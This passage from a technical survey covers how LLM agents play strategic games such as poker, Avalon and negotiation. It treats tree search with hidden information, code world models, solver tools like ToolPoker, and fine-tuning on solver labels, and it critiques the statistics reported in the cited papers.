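compared with the best response to the whole belief. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of one strategy and puts 10 per cent on another loses at most 0.18. At 99 per cent the limit is 0.02, so the loss disappears as the evidence accumulates.

The theorem has strong assumptions:

- All moves are public. The players also know the payoffs, although an extension lets each player learn its own from noisy private results.
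- Each agent considers a finite list of opponent strategies that includes the true one, and the evidence eventually singles out that strategy or others that call for the same response.
- The game is not one in which every player does better by randomising than by committing to any single move that the opponents can answer. This rules out rock-paper-scissors, where any fixed choice loses to the right reply but random play breaks even.

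Poker does not fit these assumptions. Its cards are hidden, and in Kuhn poker both players must randomise to secure the value of the game. The theorem is better suited to repeated pricing or the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even there, it sets no limit on how long the players take to reach an equilibrium and does not determine which one they reach.

It is also unclear whether LLMs update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. Kang cites research that treats learning from a prompt as approximately Bayesian, but Sobotka and colleagues found that models drift from the rule over successive rounds, though reasoning models drift more slowly.

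Kang also shows that an agent can earn less by predicting only the next move. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperating players earn 3 each and two defectors earn nothing, but a player always earns more in the current round by defecting. An agent that looks only one round ahead therefore defects every time. To sustain cooperation, it has to consider how the opponent will respond in later rounds.

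Kang tested both kinds of agent with Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games and reports that the results match the theory. The agent that looks further ahead depends heavily on its harness. The model only chooses a label for the opponent's strategy from a list, and the harness then simulates possible replies and picks the one that earns the most. The opponent was a second copy of the same model using the same procedure, so Kang could include its strategy in the list. A developer cannot count on being able to do this when the agent will face unfamiliar opponents.

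## Searching ahead when the opponent's cards are hidden

Kang's harness chose each move by simulating what would follow from it, which is a small search. A larger search builds a tree with the current position at the root. Each legal move leads to a new position, and the opponent's replies lead to further ones. Besides the rules, the search needs a way to choose moves worth trying, a prediction of the opponent's replies, and an estimate of how good a position is if the search stops there before the game ends.

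A language model can propose moves, predict the opponent's replies, and estimate the value of positions. *ReTA* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses an LLM for all three, as does PokéChamp, an agent for Pokémon battles. In *Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024), an LLM writes the program that values positions. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses LLMs to propose offers in a negotiation and predict the replies. Its simulations run until the negotiation ends, so it doesn't need to estimate the value of positions.

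### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, the most common method, grows the tree one simulation at a time and spends most simulations on moves that look good. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, combine it with a model of 2.7 billion parameters that they trained only on the text of board games, including chess. One simulation runs like this:

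1. Starting at the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each step until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
2. It calls the model, which returns the new position, the legal moves and the chance of winning after each move.
3. It takes the highest of these chances as the value of the position for the player to move.
4. It goes back along the path and updates the average value of every move it took.

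The score in the first step is

$$Q(a) + C\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

*Q*(*a*) is the average result of move *a* so far, *P*(*a*) is the probability the model initially gave it, *N*(*a*) is the number of simulations that have tried it, *N* is the total for all moves in that position, and *C* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the search has seldom tried.

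Suppose *C* is 1. Move A has a starting probability of 0.7 and an average result of 0.55 over eight tries. Move B has a starting probability of 0.3 and a result of 0.50 from its only try. A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.95, so the next simulation tries B. If that simulation returns 0.20, B's score falls to 0.67 while A's rises to 0.80, and the search returns to A. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so the simulated replies tend to be good.

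Searching raised the chess model's estimated Elo rating from 2923 to 2988 with 100 simulations per move, and to 3209 with 2,000. The researchers' own tournament ratings imply that the version with 2,000 simulations would take about 88 per cent of the points against the version without search. The absolute ratings are less certain, because they are based on fast games that the searching version is too slow to play. Schultz and colleagues also trained the model to write out a search within a single reply.

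This success depended on good estimates of position values, which the model learned from positions scored by strong game programs. It also depended on both players seeing the whole board.

### Searching as if the coin were visible

In poker, the opponent's cards are hidden, so the exact starting position for the search is unknown. A simple coin game shows why a program can't solve this by dealing the opponent random hands, searching each deal as if both hands were face up, and averaging the results.

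A player can take a sure 0.6 or guess which way up a hidden coin lies. A correct guess pays 1 and a wrong one pays nothing. If the coin is fair, guessing is worth 0.5, so the player should take the 0.6. Now suppose that a program fixes the coin at the start of each simulation and searches from there. When the coin is heads, the search finds that guessing heads pays 1. When it is tails, guessing tails pays 1. The search guesses right in every simulated world, so it values guessing at 1 and turns down the 0.6. It has averaged the best guess for each world, when it should have looked for the guess with the best average:

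$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(1,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,1) = 1, \qquad \max\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(1+0),\ \tfrac{1}{2}(0+1)\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Game researchers call this error strategy fusion because the search combines two strategies that a real player could combine only by seeing the coin. Running more simulations does not help.

The error also makes information look worthless. If the player could pay 0.1 to look at the coin first, doing so would be the best choice, worth 0.9. The search would still choose the blind guess, which it scores at 1.

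The same thing happens in Kuhn poker when a player with the Queen considers checking and looks ahead to the opponent's bet. At equilibrium, one such bet in four is a bluff, and calling earns no more on average than folding. A search that uses the bettor's card calls against the Jack, which gains 3 chips compared with folding, and folds against the King. It therefore values the situation at 3/4 of a chip more than folding, which no strategy can earn without seeing the card.

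### Information-set search and belief sampling

Information-set search corrects the error by keeping one record for each information set. Simulations with heads and simulations with tails then count towards the same average for "guess heads", which settles at 0.5. In the version that Light and colleagues use, the score of move *a* in information set *I* is

$$\text{score}(I,a) = \sum_{s \in I} \pi_B(s)\,\text{score}(s,a)$$

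Here *s* ranges over the possible hidden states, π<sub>*B*</sub>(*s*) is the probability of each state under the agent's belief, and score(*s*, *a*) is the score from the previous formula, except that its average also includes an initial value estimate.

In belief sampling, each simulation starts by drawing the hidden facts from the agent's belief. If the player has good reason to think that the coin shows heads 70 per cent of the time, guessing heads is worth 0.7 and beats the sure payment. But if the coin is fair, a player with the same belief still guesses heads and earns 0.1 less on average than the sure payment. Search can't correct a bad belief. The small models that Kingston and colleagues tested misplaced at least a quarter of the probability.

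Even with correct beliefs, this kind of search does not solve poker. In Kuhn poker, the value of calling with the Queen depends on how often the opponent bets with the Jack and with the King, whereas a chess position has the same value whatever the players would have done in other positions. An evaluator that looks at one deal at a time cannot work out the value of that call. The search also returns a single best move, but equilibrium play often needs a mixture of moves, and CFR is designed to find such mixtures.

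The evaluator can also reintroduce strategy fusion. One of the published *Strategist* heuristics uses every player's true role and gives the good side an 80 per cent chance of winning if a proposed team contains no traitor, and 20 per cent otherwise. These estimates are accurate only if they account for most players not knowing who the traitors are.

### Heuristics that an LLM writes and improves

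Calling an LLM for every position in a tree is slow and expensive. In *Strategist*, the LLM instead writes a Python function that takes a position and returns each player's expected score or chance of winning. The tree search can then run this function thousands of times at almost no cost.

The early functions can be poor. One for Goofspiel gave a bonus to whichever player had played more cards, although both players bid at the same time. To improve the functions, Light and colleagues run games between them, using tree search to choose the moves. The program finds positions where a function's estimate was far from the search's estimate, describes them to the LLM and asks for ideas for improvement, which it adds to a queue. The LLM then applies one idea at a time to one of the better functions, and the program records how much the idea helped so that it can reuse successful ideas on other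 functions.

The queue appears to help. In a Goofspiel tournament between functions that GPT-3.5 wrote, those from the full method won by an average of 1.5 points (±0.99), while those from a similar method without the queue lost by an average of 0.48 (±0.38).

The heuristics also beat neural networks that had learned from the same small number of self-play games. In Avalon, a hidden-role game, *Strategist* won 44 per cent of games after 160 practice games, against 33 per cent for a method that combines a network with CFR. The networks improved with more practice, so the heuristics may have an advantage only when practice games are scarce.

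In Avalon, a few traitors know each other and try to sabotage a series of quests, while most of the loyal players do not know who the traitors are. An LLM reads the discussion and updates the probability that each player is a traitor. The search samples possible role assignments from these probabilities to pick an action, and the LLM writes a message to support it. The agent stores a separate probability for each player, not for each combination of players, so it cannot represent a suspicion that two particular players are working together.

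*Strategist* won 61.1 per cent of its games (±5.5) against ReCon, an agent that prompts an LLM to think about what other players are thinking. It won 52.5 per cent (±2.5) against ReAct, which only prompts the LLM to think before acting, and that is not clearly more than half. In 30 games, each with one person and five copies of the agent, people won 36.7 per cent and the agents 33.3 per cent. Light and colleagues call this comparable to human performance, but the 95 per cent interval on the difference is about ±21 percentage points. Participants rated the agent better than people at hiding its role and worse at reasoning and cooperation.

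### Looking ahead in plain text

ReTA uses the LLM for the whole search. The model is prompted to predict the opponent's future moves one after another and to assign a reward to the resulting situations. Two related agents show the practical limits of this approach. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), the model writes out the expected reward of each move and passes parts of the tree to new prompts, but the trees and rules of larger games often exceeded its context window and made its reasoning less reliable. *K-Level Reasoning* (2024) predicts the opponent's move in a separate model call, and each further level of reasoning about what the opponent expects the agent to do requires more calls.

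Chen and colleagues reran ReTA on DeepSeek v4 flash, with thinking mode off, in the tests they used for SAGE. In Leduc it won 58.1 per cent of its games, more than any other agent, but earned only 0.38 chips a game, compared with 0.78 for a plain prompt, so it must have won many small pots and lost some large ones. It also earned less than the plain prompt in Goofspiel (0.80 points against 1.44) and slightly more in Liar's Dice (0.29 against 0.22). With 360 games of each, luck could explain any of these differences. The Liar's Dice figure is also doubtful because it does not match the reported win rate, a problem Suspicion-Agent's figure shares.

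The poor results may be partly due to the model contradicting itself as it looks ahead. When Chen and colleagues examined free-form planning in Leduc, they found that a model may make an assumption at one step, for example about the opponent's card, and reverse it at the next without new evidence. They report in their introduction that over 47 per cent of planning steps are unsupported, and in a later section that up to 65 per cent of rollouts, or simulated continuations, are unsupported. They cite the same chart for both figures.

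The paper doesn't explain the difference, but both figures can be right. A rollout contains several steps and fails if any step fails, so rollouts should fail more often than steps. If each step had an independent 47 per cent chance of failing, 72 per cent of two-step rollouts would fail. "Up to" also suggests that 65 per cent is a maximum, not an average. A cautious summary is that about half of the planning steps were unsupported.

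The mistake in free-form planning is that the hidden fact changes partway through, whereas in the coin game it stayed the same but the simulated player could see it. A sound simulation keeps the opponent's card fixed throughout and makes each player choose without seeing the other's card. Ordinary code can enforce both rules, which is one reason to have an LLM write a simulator instead of acting as one.

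### Simulating the other side of a negotiation

Liu and colleagues study a case where look-ahead in text works better. A buyer and a seller bargain repeatedly over an item. The seller's cost is 43 and the buyer's budget is 63, and neither knows the other's number. Each negotiation lasts at most ten turns, and both sides get nothing if they fail to agree.

LLMs did not learn much from this repetition by themselves. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained 20 times with a full record of past rounds, their rewards mostly stayed the same. The method that Liu and colleagues propose adds a search at each turn:

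1. The LLM lists five different strategies and writes an offer and a message for each.
2. A second LLM call plays the opponent. It reads the record of past negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and predicts the reply. When it is unsure, the prompt tells it to assume the reply that is best for the agent.
3. The two continue the simulated negotiation to the end, and the program works out the agent's reward.
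4. The agent sends the message that led to the highest reward.

The idea comes from fictitious play, a classic learning method in which a player repeatedly makes the best response to the opponent's average past behaviour. The optimistic assumption encourages the agent to test ambitious offers. If the real opponent rejects one, the rejection is added to the record and should improve later predictions. In a single negotiation, the agent would have no later round in which to use what it learned.

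The table shows gains over a plain prompt against Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly between 1 and 3 in the paper's reward units.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4, buyer / seller | Qwen3, buyer / seller | Llama 3.3, buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode | +2.0 / −1.5 | −0.4 / +11.2 | Not available |
| Five offers, and a model picks the best | +0.7 / +2.1 | +4.1 / +18.1 | −1.8 / +10.6 |
| Five offers, with all simulations in one reply | 0.0 / +1.4 | +2.6 / +11.1 | +0.3 / +5.3 |
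| Five independently sampled offers, with a separate opponent model | −1.2 / +2.8 | +1.6 / +11.6 | −1.8 / −1.3 |
| Five offers from different strategies, with a separate opponent model | +3.0 / +2.8 | +10.0 / +18.5 | +4.8 / +14.7 |

The last two rows differ only in how the LLM produces the offers. Independent samples tend to be similar, so the search has few distinct offers to compare. Using a separate opponent model also worked better than a single long reply in which the model simulated both sides. The advantage is small for Claude, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer reasoning models may gain less.

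The accuracy of the opponent model limits how well the method can perform. Liu and colleagues measure the model's error at each opponent turn as the largest difference between the predicted and true probability of any event. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the estimated value of an offer is wrong by at most the sum of these errors. The agent can lose up to twice this sum, because the search may overestimate one offer and underestimate another. Liu and colleagues incorrectly give the limit as the sum itself. For example, suppose the opponent would accept offer A with probability 0.6 and offer B with probability 0.4, and acceptance gives a reward of 1. A model that puts both probabilities at about 0.5 is wrong by 0.1, but choosing B lowers the expected reward by 0.2. Over five opponent turns, an error of 0.05 at each could lower the expected reward by as much as half of the maximum.

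The predictions improved with experience. As the record grew, simulations with the opponent model more often produced the same best offer as simulations with the real opponent.

### When search repays its cost

| Search | Compared with | Extra cost | Change in result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 100 simulations | Same model without search | About 100 model calls a move instead of 1 | +65 Elo |
| Chess, 2,000 simulations | Same model without search | About 2,000 calls a move | +286 Elo |
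| Strategist in Avalon | ReAct | 2.9 times the tokens | Won 52.5 per cent |
| ReTA in Leduc | Plain prompt | 27 times the tokens; 28 calls a game instead of 2 | −0.40 chips |
| ReTA in Liar's Dice | Plain prompt | 34 times the tokens; 43 calls instead of 4 | +0.07 points |
| ReTA in Goofspiel | Plain prompt | 23 times the tokens; 29 calls instead of 5 | −0.64 points |
| Negotiation, 4 offers (Gemini) | Plain prompt | 11 times the tokens | +12.1 |
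| Negotiation, 10 offers (Gemini) | Plain prompt | 29 times the tokens | +12.7 |

Search helped most clearly where the simulations gave the agent new information. In negotiation, each simulation ends in a deal or no deal, and the rules determine the reward. In chess, the value estimates came from strong game programs. ReTA, by contrast, uses the same model to generate positions and evaluate them, so errors in one step carry over into the next.

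The gains also level off as the number of offers grows. With Gemini, raising the number from four to ten used about two and a half times as many tokens for almost no further gain. Llama still seemed to benefit from an increase from four to six, so a developer has to find the right number for each model. Running the simulations in parallel limits the delay but doesn't reduce the cost.

If a hold'em agent ran 100 simulations for each move, and each simulation cost as much as an ordinary move, the agent would cost $7 to $30 a hand at the prices Li and colleagues paid for PokerSkill. A 5,000-hand test would cost $35,000 to $150,000. Search at that scale needs a small model or ordinary code to evaluate positions.

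Code-based search can also be a poor guide. When Chen and colleagues replaced SAGE's equilibrium probabilities in Leduc with the results of a search in code, its winnings fell by about a quarter, to 0.84 chips a game, little more than with the plain prompt. If a game is small enough to solve, computing time is better used to solve it than to search at every move.

Where no solution exists, a developer can first try asking for several different moves and having a model pick one, without simulation. With Qwen3 as the seller, this achieved a gain of 18.1, compared with 18.5 for the full method, but with Qwen3 as the buyer it achieved less than half of the full method's gain.

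## Letting the model call a solver or write a program that plays

Ordinary code calculates more reliably than a language model, so an agent can let code choose its moves. If a solver for the game exists, the model can call it. Otherwise, the model can write a program that encodes the rules, which a search algorithm then uses to find moves, or a program that plays the game directly. This removes most arithmetic and probability errors, but the model can introduce new errors when it queries the solver or writes the code.

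### ToolPoker

Dai and colleagues found that models rely on rules of thumb and get basic facts wrong, so they built ToolPoker, which trains a model to consult a poker solver. At each decision, the model starts to reason, writes a query describing the position, and gets the answer back as text. It then finishes its reasoning and names a move. A single query returns the solver's move, the hand's equity (its chance of winning if the hand is played out) and the players' ranges, because with several tools, a mistake in one call can spoil the next.

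Training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates about 5,000 examples of professional-style reasoning, into which code has inserted solver queries and their results. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and learns from a reward:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \alpha_f R_{\text{format}} + \alpha_t R_{\text{tool}}$$

The first term rewards a move that matches the solver's, the second a reply with the right structure, and the third a query that runs. The weights α set how much the last two count.

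The table gives the total chips that Qwen2.5-7B won or lost over 100 games against each opponent. NFSP, DQN and DMC are programs trained by reinforcement learning. DeepCFR, which replaces CFR+ in limit hold'em, approximates CFR with a neural network.

| Opponent | Leduc, plain model | Leduc, ToolPoker | Limit hold'em, plain model | Limit hold'em, ToolPoker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFSP | −57.5 | +11.5 | −53.5 | +60.5 |
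| DQN | −93.0 | +18.0 | −188.0 | +63.0 |
| DMC | −73.0 | +1.0 | −144.0 | +61.5 |
| CFR+ or DeepCFR | −68.5 | −3.0 | −101.0 | −5.0 |
| Average | −73.0 | +6.8 | −121.6 | +45.0 |

The result of a 100-game Leduc match has a standard deviation of roughly 40 chips, so ToolPoker's loss of 3.0 chips to CFR+ does not show that it plays almost as well as the solver. The average improvement of 80 chips is nearly three standard errors, so the gain is real, but its size is uncertain.

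The answer reward matters most. A version trained without it could still call the solver, but its moves followed the solver's output less closely, and it lost 54.5 chips to CFR+, not much better than the plain model. Versions trained without the format reward or the tool reward lost only 4.0 and 5.5 chips, respectively.

Rewarding the model for matching a single solver move can also discourage bluffing. Suppose equilibrium play bluffs with the Jack one time in three, and the training label is one random draw from that strategy. A model that bluffs at this rate matches the label 5/9 of the time, but one that never bluffs matches it 2/3 of the time. The problem disappears if the solver's reply to the model is the same draw as the label, because the model can then copy it.

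### What the model adds to the solver's move

Dai and colleagues found two kinds of error in the trained agent. It sometimes described the position wrongly in its query to the solver, or received the right move and played a different one. A developer can avoid both errors without any training by having code send the query and play the reply, since the harness already has the position. If the goal is equilibrium play, involving the model can only make the solver's moves worse.

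The model does add an explanation. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, scored ToolPoker's reasoning in Leduc between 1.91 and 1.96 out of 2 on use of theory, factual accuracy and consistency with the move. However, the solver chose the move by minimizing regret, and the model wrote its reasons to fit that move. The explanation may therefore be sound poker advice without describing how the agent reached its decision.

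A model could also improve results by departing from equilibrium against weak opponents, as SAGE tries to do, but ToolPoker's answer reward penalizes such departures. Developers can test whether a tool-using model adds anything to the solver's play by running the solver alone against the same opponents, as PokerSkill did when it ran its rules without a model.

### Letting a solver choose how to speak

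A solver needs a list of moves and a payoff for every ending, and a conversation has neither. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, supply both with language models:

1. A move is an instruction to the speaking model. In a game of trading fruit, the instructions are to sound calm, assertive or submissive, or to use any tone.
2. The model writes a message that follows the instruction. The game tree treats the message as a chance event, like a dealt card. Both players see the message, but the instruction and each player's valuation of the fruit stay private.
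3. When the conversation ends, another model reads it and estimates each player's payoff.
4. CFR computes a probability for each instruction at each point. During play, the harness draws one and adds it to the prompt.

Gemp and colleagues tested solver-guided PaLM 2 models on 200 generated games each of debate, meeting scheduling and fruit trading. Against an unguided opponent, following the solver raised the average payoff by 0.106 in debate, 0.037 in scheduling and 0.038 in trading. When both players followed it, they could gain much less by switching strategies, only 0.024, 0.010 and 0.009 respectively.

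These figures come from a game the researchers constructed, in which a language model decides who did well, so they do not show that the guided agent would persuade a person. The speaking model may also fail to carry out the instruction. In debate, a separate model recognized the intended style in 75 of 100 messages.

The tree also requires many model calls. With four tones and four messages, it needs 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340, even with only one version of each message. A real opponent will almost never send one of those exact messages. Gemp and colleagues therefore trained a small network on solved games to pick instructions in new conversations. They computed that players at equilibrium would choose the network-guided model over the unguided one to speak for them about 76 per cent of the time in fruit trading and 44 per cent in scheduling, so the guidance carried over to new games in fruit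 trading but not in scheduling.

### Rules and hidden states as a program

Many games have exact rules but no solver. For these games, an LLM can turn the written rules into a program, called a code world model, that a search algorithm uses as its simulator. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and recordings of five matches played with random moves. The model wrote Python functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move, the chance events, what each player sees and the payoffs. Code then turned every recorded move into a test. When a test failed, the model received the error message and revised the program, for up to 500 calls.

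A game with hidden information also needs a sampler, a function that takes what one player has seen and generates a complete history consistent with it, including the hidden cards. Code tests each sample by replaying it through the written rules and checking that the player would have seen the same things. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) requires the same kind of function from smaller models.

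The test checks only whether a sampled history is possible, not whether the sampler gives each history the right probability. In Leduc, a sampler that deals the opponent any unseen card with equal probability passes every test, even when the opponent has just raised twice and probably holds a good hand. The search then starts from a belief that doesn't account for the betting.

The agent ran 1,000 simulations of information-set search for each move. The table shows the results when the recordings included the hidden cards, averaged over 100 matches from each seat. Quadranto and Hand of War are new games the researchers invented, so the model could not have seen them in training.

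| Game | Model calls to write the program | Accuracy on new games: rules / sampler | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves | Against the same search with the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | 4 | 99.8% / 100% | +0.8 chips a game | −0.2 chips a game |
| Bargaining | 23 | 98.3% / 100% | 8.9 points to 4.0 | 7.8 points to 5.4 |
| Quadranto | 6 | 100% / 98.6% | Won 83%, lost 13% | Won 9%, lost 5% |
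| Hand of War | 144 | 98.1% / 93.6% | Won 34%, lost 59% | Won 26%, lost 67% |
| Gin rummy | 500 (the limit) | 74.6% / 53.8% | Won by forfeit | Lost by forfeit |

The method works well in the first three games. In Leduc, the program's result against the true rules could easily be due to chance, and its lead over Gemini is between two and three standard errors, assuming about 4 chips change hands in a typical game.

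In gin rummy, the model never learned the rules, which include scoring in several steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro forfeited 199 of 200 games by making illegal moves or failing to answer, and the written program forfeited 94 per cent of its games against the search that used the true rules. A player who forfeits loses 123 points, and every average score equals 123 times the difference in forfeit rates, so the scores contain no information about strategy.

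Forfeits also affect the headline result that the agent beat or matched Gemini in nine of ten games. In backgammon, one of the five games without hidden information, Gemini forfeited all 200 games. Lehrach and colleagues did not show the players which moves were legal. Listing the legal moves would remove much of the advantage the agent gained from forfeits.

In Hand of War, program errors can look like weak play. The agent lost to a player who moved at random, and it forfeited 50 of the 118 games it lost to Gemini. When the recordings left out the hidden cards, the model wrote a different program, which beat the random player. Against Gemini, this program won 48 per cent of its games and lost 34 per cent. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that leaving out the hidden cards let the model represent the game more simply.

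### Wrong rules that pass the tests

A program that passes every test can still be wrong about a rule that decides many games. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small board game in which the player with more material wins if the game reaches its move limit. This tiebreak decides 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of games between competent players. An agent whose program lacked the rule won 40.4 per cent of its games, compared with 49.5 per cent for an agent with the full rules. The incomplete program still agreed with the true game in at least 98 per cent of the positions that the search visited.

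If a random game triggers a rule with probability *r*, then *N* random games all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The expected harm from an omitted rule that costs *c* in win rate is

$$c\,(1 - r)^N$$

For *r* = 0.025, a set of five test games like those of Lehrach and colleagues would miss the tiebreak 88 per cent of the time. A set of 100 would miss it 8 per cent of the time, and a set of about 182 would miss it 1 per cent of the time.

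When the written rules left out the tiebreak, neither of the two OpenAI models tested worked it out from recorded games, even when the researcher chose recordings that showed it. More recordings helped to detect the omission but not to repair it. The models translated the rules they were given, so checking that the rulebook is complete is more useful than collecting more recordings.

Samplers can fail in the same way. Aguilar Martín built a minimal game, Beacon, and a deliberately wrong sampler for it. The sampler passed all 8,156 checks on random play, but the agent that used it lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a competent search exposed the fault. A developer can run a similar check by comparing logs of real matches with the program's predictions.

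### Programs that play by themselves

An LLM can also write a program that plays the game. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with one simple program and repeats a loop 20 times. In each round, code runs all the programs against each other and computes an equilibrium mixture of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes a new program to beat that mixture, and the new program joins the set. In the strongest version, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses an LLM to mutate and select code, improves each new program before it joins.

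Hennes and colleagues tested the final mixtures in matches of 100 hands of Leduc:

| Method | Against CFR+ | Average over CFR+, an always-calling and an always-folding player |
|---|---|---|
| Written programs, AlphaEvolve | −4.4 chips | +49.3 chips |
| Written programs, revised when they lose | −9.8 | +43.8 |
| Written programs, first draft | −19.6 | +40.4 |
| Neural networks in the same loop | −58.4 | +13.3 |
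| CFR+ | 0.0 | +39.8 |

The best programs used no solver or language model during play and lost about as little to CFR+ as ToolPoker did. They won 110 chips from the player who always calls, while CFR+ won 62. The highest-scoring individual program counts how often the opponent folds and uses that rate to calculate the value of a raise. It therefore stops bluffing against a player who never folds and raises only with strong hands.

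The test included only three opponents, none of which tried to mislead the programs. A player could fold often at first to get such a program to bluff, then start calling. Knowing the program's code would also help an opponent. When Shadarevian and colleagues tested models against written programs, the models gained about 0.7 chips a game from knowing the code.

Husky Hold'em Bench has models write poker bots that compete against each other. Bots can play many more hands than would be practical if the model chose every move, which reduces the role of luck. However, a model that writes good bots may play poorly when it chooses the moves itself.

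### Algorithms that LLMs discover

The same approach can improve the solvers themselves. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite three parts of CFR: how it adds up regrets, how it turns them into a strategy, and how it averages the strategies. They scored each variant by its exploitability after 1,000 iterations on four small games. In 15 of 18 games, the winning variant, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability of the CFR versions compared.

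VAD-CFR's most important change is to leave the first 500 iterations out of the average, since early strategies are poor. Without this delay, exploitability on the 14 games not used in the search typically rose about a hundredfold. The number 500 suits a run of 1,000 iterations and would need to change for a shorter run. Some of the other changes fitted the training games too closely. A simplified version was typically about six times as exploitable as VAD-CFR on the four training games but 24 per cent less exploitable on the other 14.

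*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* used Gemini 3.5 Flash to rewrite tree search and compared the resulting algorithms with 15 established versions on more than 400 games. With 50 milliseconds a move, the new algorithms ranked above the standard search formula in 62 per cent of 19 unfamiliar human-designed games and 70 per cent of 360 generated ones. Dedicated programs for games such as chess and Go, set to medium or high difficulty, still won nearly every game against them.

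In games with hidden information, search was still a poor substitute for a solver. The best search version found had an exploitability of 0.91 in Leduc poker, where equilibrium play scores zero. Adding an LLM-written sampler that used the opponent's moves to infer its cards raised exploitability to 1.21, because a worst-case opponent can exploit the sampler's assumptions.

### What each method needs

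| Method | What must already exist | Work before play | Work at each move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness calls a solver | A solver for the game | None | One solver query |
| ToolPoker | A solver for the game | About 5,000 examples, then reinforcement learning | A model reply and a solver query |
| Solver-guided dialogue | A list of instructions and a model that can judge the outcome | A tree of model calls | One instruction and a model reply |
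| Code world model | Complete written rules and a few recorded games | 2 to 144 model calls in the games it could learn | 1,000 simulations in code |
| Written player | Complete written rules and a simulator for testing | Repeated writing and testing | Ordinary code |

If 1,000 simulations take too long, a developer can train a small neural network inside the program the model wrote and let it choose moves directly. Lehrach and colleagues trained each network for 10 million practice steps. The networks beat the search in Bargaining and Hand of War and lost to it in Leduc and Quadranto.

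For a small game with exact rules but no existing solver, it is better to have the model write the rules as a program and then solve it with CFR. Aguilar Martín's software runs CFR+ on the same functions that the search uses. The approach is impractical for a game as large as no-limit hold'em, and it does not extend to free conversation, where no rules determine the value of a sentence. In a game that mixes talk with formal moves, code can still handle the votes or trades, as the search in *Strategist* does for the quests in Avalon.

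## Fine-tuning on the moves of solvers and experts

An agent that calls a solver needs it at every move. A developer can instead run the solver in advance on many positions, then fine-tune the model by changing its weights so that it makes the same moves without the solver. Expert players can supply the training moves when no good solver exists.

### From positions to a trained model

1. Choose the positions. Ordinary play gives a lopsided sample, because players fold most hands. Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *PokerBench*, built a test of 11,000 positions and a training set of 560,000 from six-player no-limit hold'em. Always folding would have scored close to 90 per cent on an unbalanced test, so they gave folds, calls, checks and bets equal shares.
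2. Label each position with a move. Maugin and Cazenave (2025), in *SpinGPT*, used 320,000 decisions that Maugin had made as a professional in three-player online tournaments, followed by 270,000 hands labelled by a solver. They point out that an earlier model, *PokerGPT* (2024), learned from records of low-stakes games, where the players were weak and their cards often unknown.
3. Decide whether to add written reasoning. A solver gives no reasons, so another model has to write them. Ordinary poker text is a poor substitute. In a trial by Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, training on forum posts taught an open model the vocabulary of poker but not how to play a range of hands.
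4. Train the model to give the labelled reply. Many projects use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. SpinGPT added about 10 million weights to a model of 8 billion, and the first stage took 10 hours on one graphics processor.
5. Test the model on new positions, and then in full games.

### Why one move per position is a poor label

Suppose that a solver bets a certain hand 60 per cent of the time and checks it 40 per cent of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. If the label is always "bet" and the model bets with probability *p*, this loss is −log *p*, which is smallest at *p* = 1. The trained model therefore bets every time. If the target is the solver's full distribution, the loss is

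$$-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at *p* = 0.6. Drawing each label at random from the solver's distribution has the same effect on average, provided that similar positions come up often enough.

When a solver mixes betting and checking in a position, neither move is best, because both earn the same on average at equilibrium, as calling and folding do with the Queen in Kuhn poker. PokerBench uses positions where the solver makes one move more than half the time, and takes that move as the label. SpinGPT's solver labels are the moves with the highest computed value. Where the solver mixes, small errors in its calculations can determine which move gets the label.

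Kuhn poker shows how exploitable this can make a player. In one equilibrium, the first player bluffs with the Jack one time in three. If every mixture in that equilibrium is replaced with its more likely move, neither player ever bluffs, the first player always calls with the Queen, and the second player always folds it to a bet. Both players would score 100 per cent on a test with single-move labels, because they match the equilibrium's most likely move at every information set. Yet a best response wins 1/6 of a chip per hand against either of them, whereas at equilibrium the second player wins 1/18 and the first player loses 1/18. Averaged over the two seats, the exploitability is 0.167 chips per hand, more than a third of the 0.458 for random play.

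Drawing the test labels from the solver's distribution does not fix the test. In the 60/40 position, always betting matches 60 per cent of the labels, while mixing correctly matches only 52 per cent. ToolPoker's answer reward can discourage bluffing for the same reason. A better measure is the distance between the model's distribution and the solver's. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues average the absolute differences in probability over the available moves, which gives 0 for the correct mixture and 0.4 for always betting.

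The harness can also undo good training. At temperature 0.1, which Zhuang and colleagues used to test ready-made models, a model that had learned the 60/40 mixture exactly would bet 98 per cent of the time if each move were a single token. The harness can avoid this by drawing the move itself, as described earlier. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that models follow prescribed probabilities closely when they have an external random number generator, but do not reliably choose equilibrium probabilities themselves.

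### Training on the full distribution

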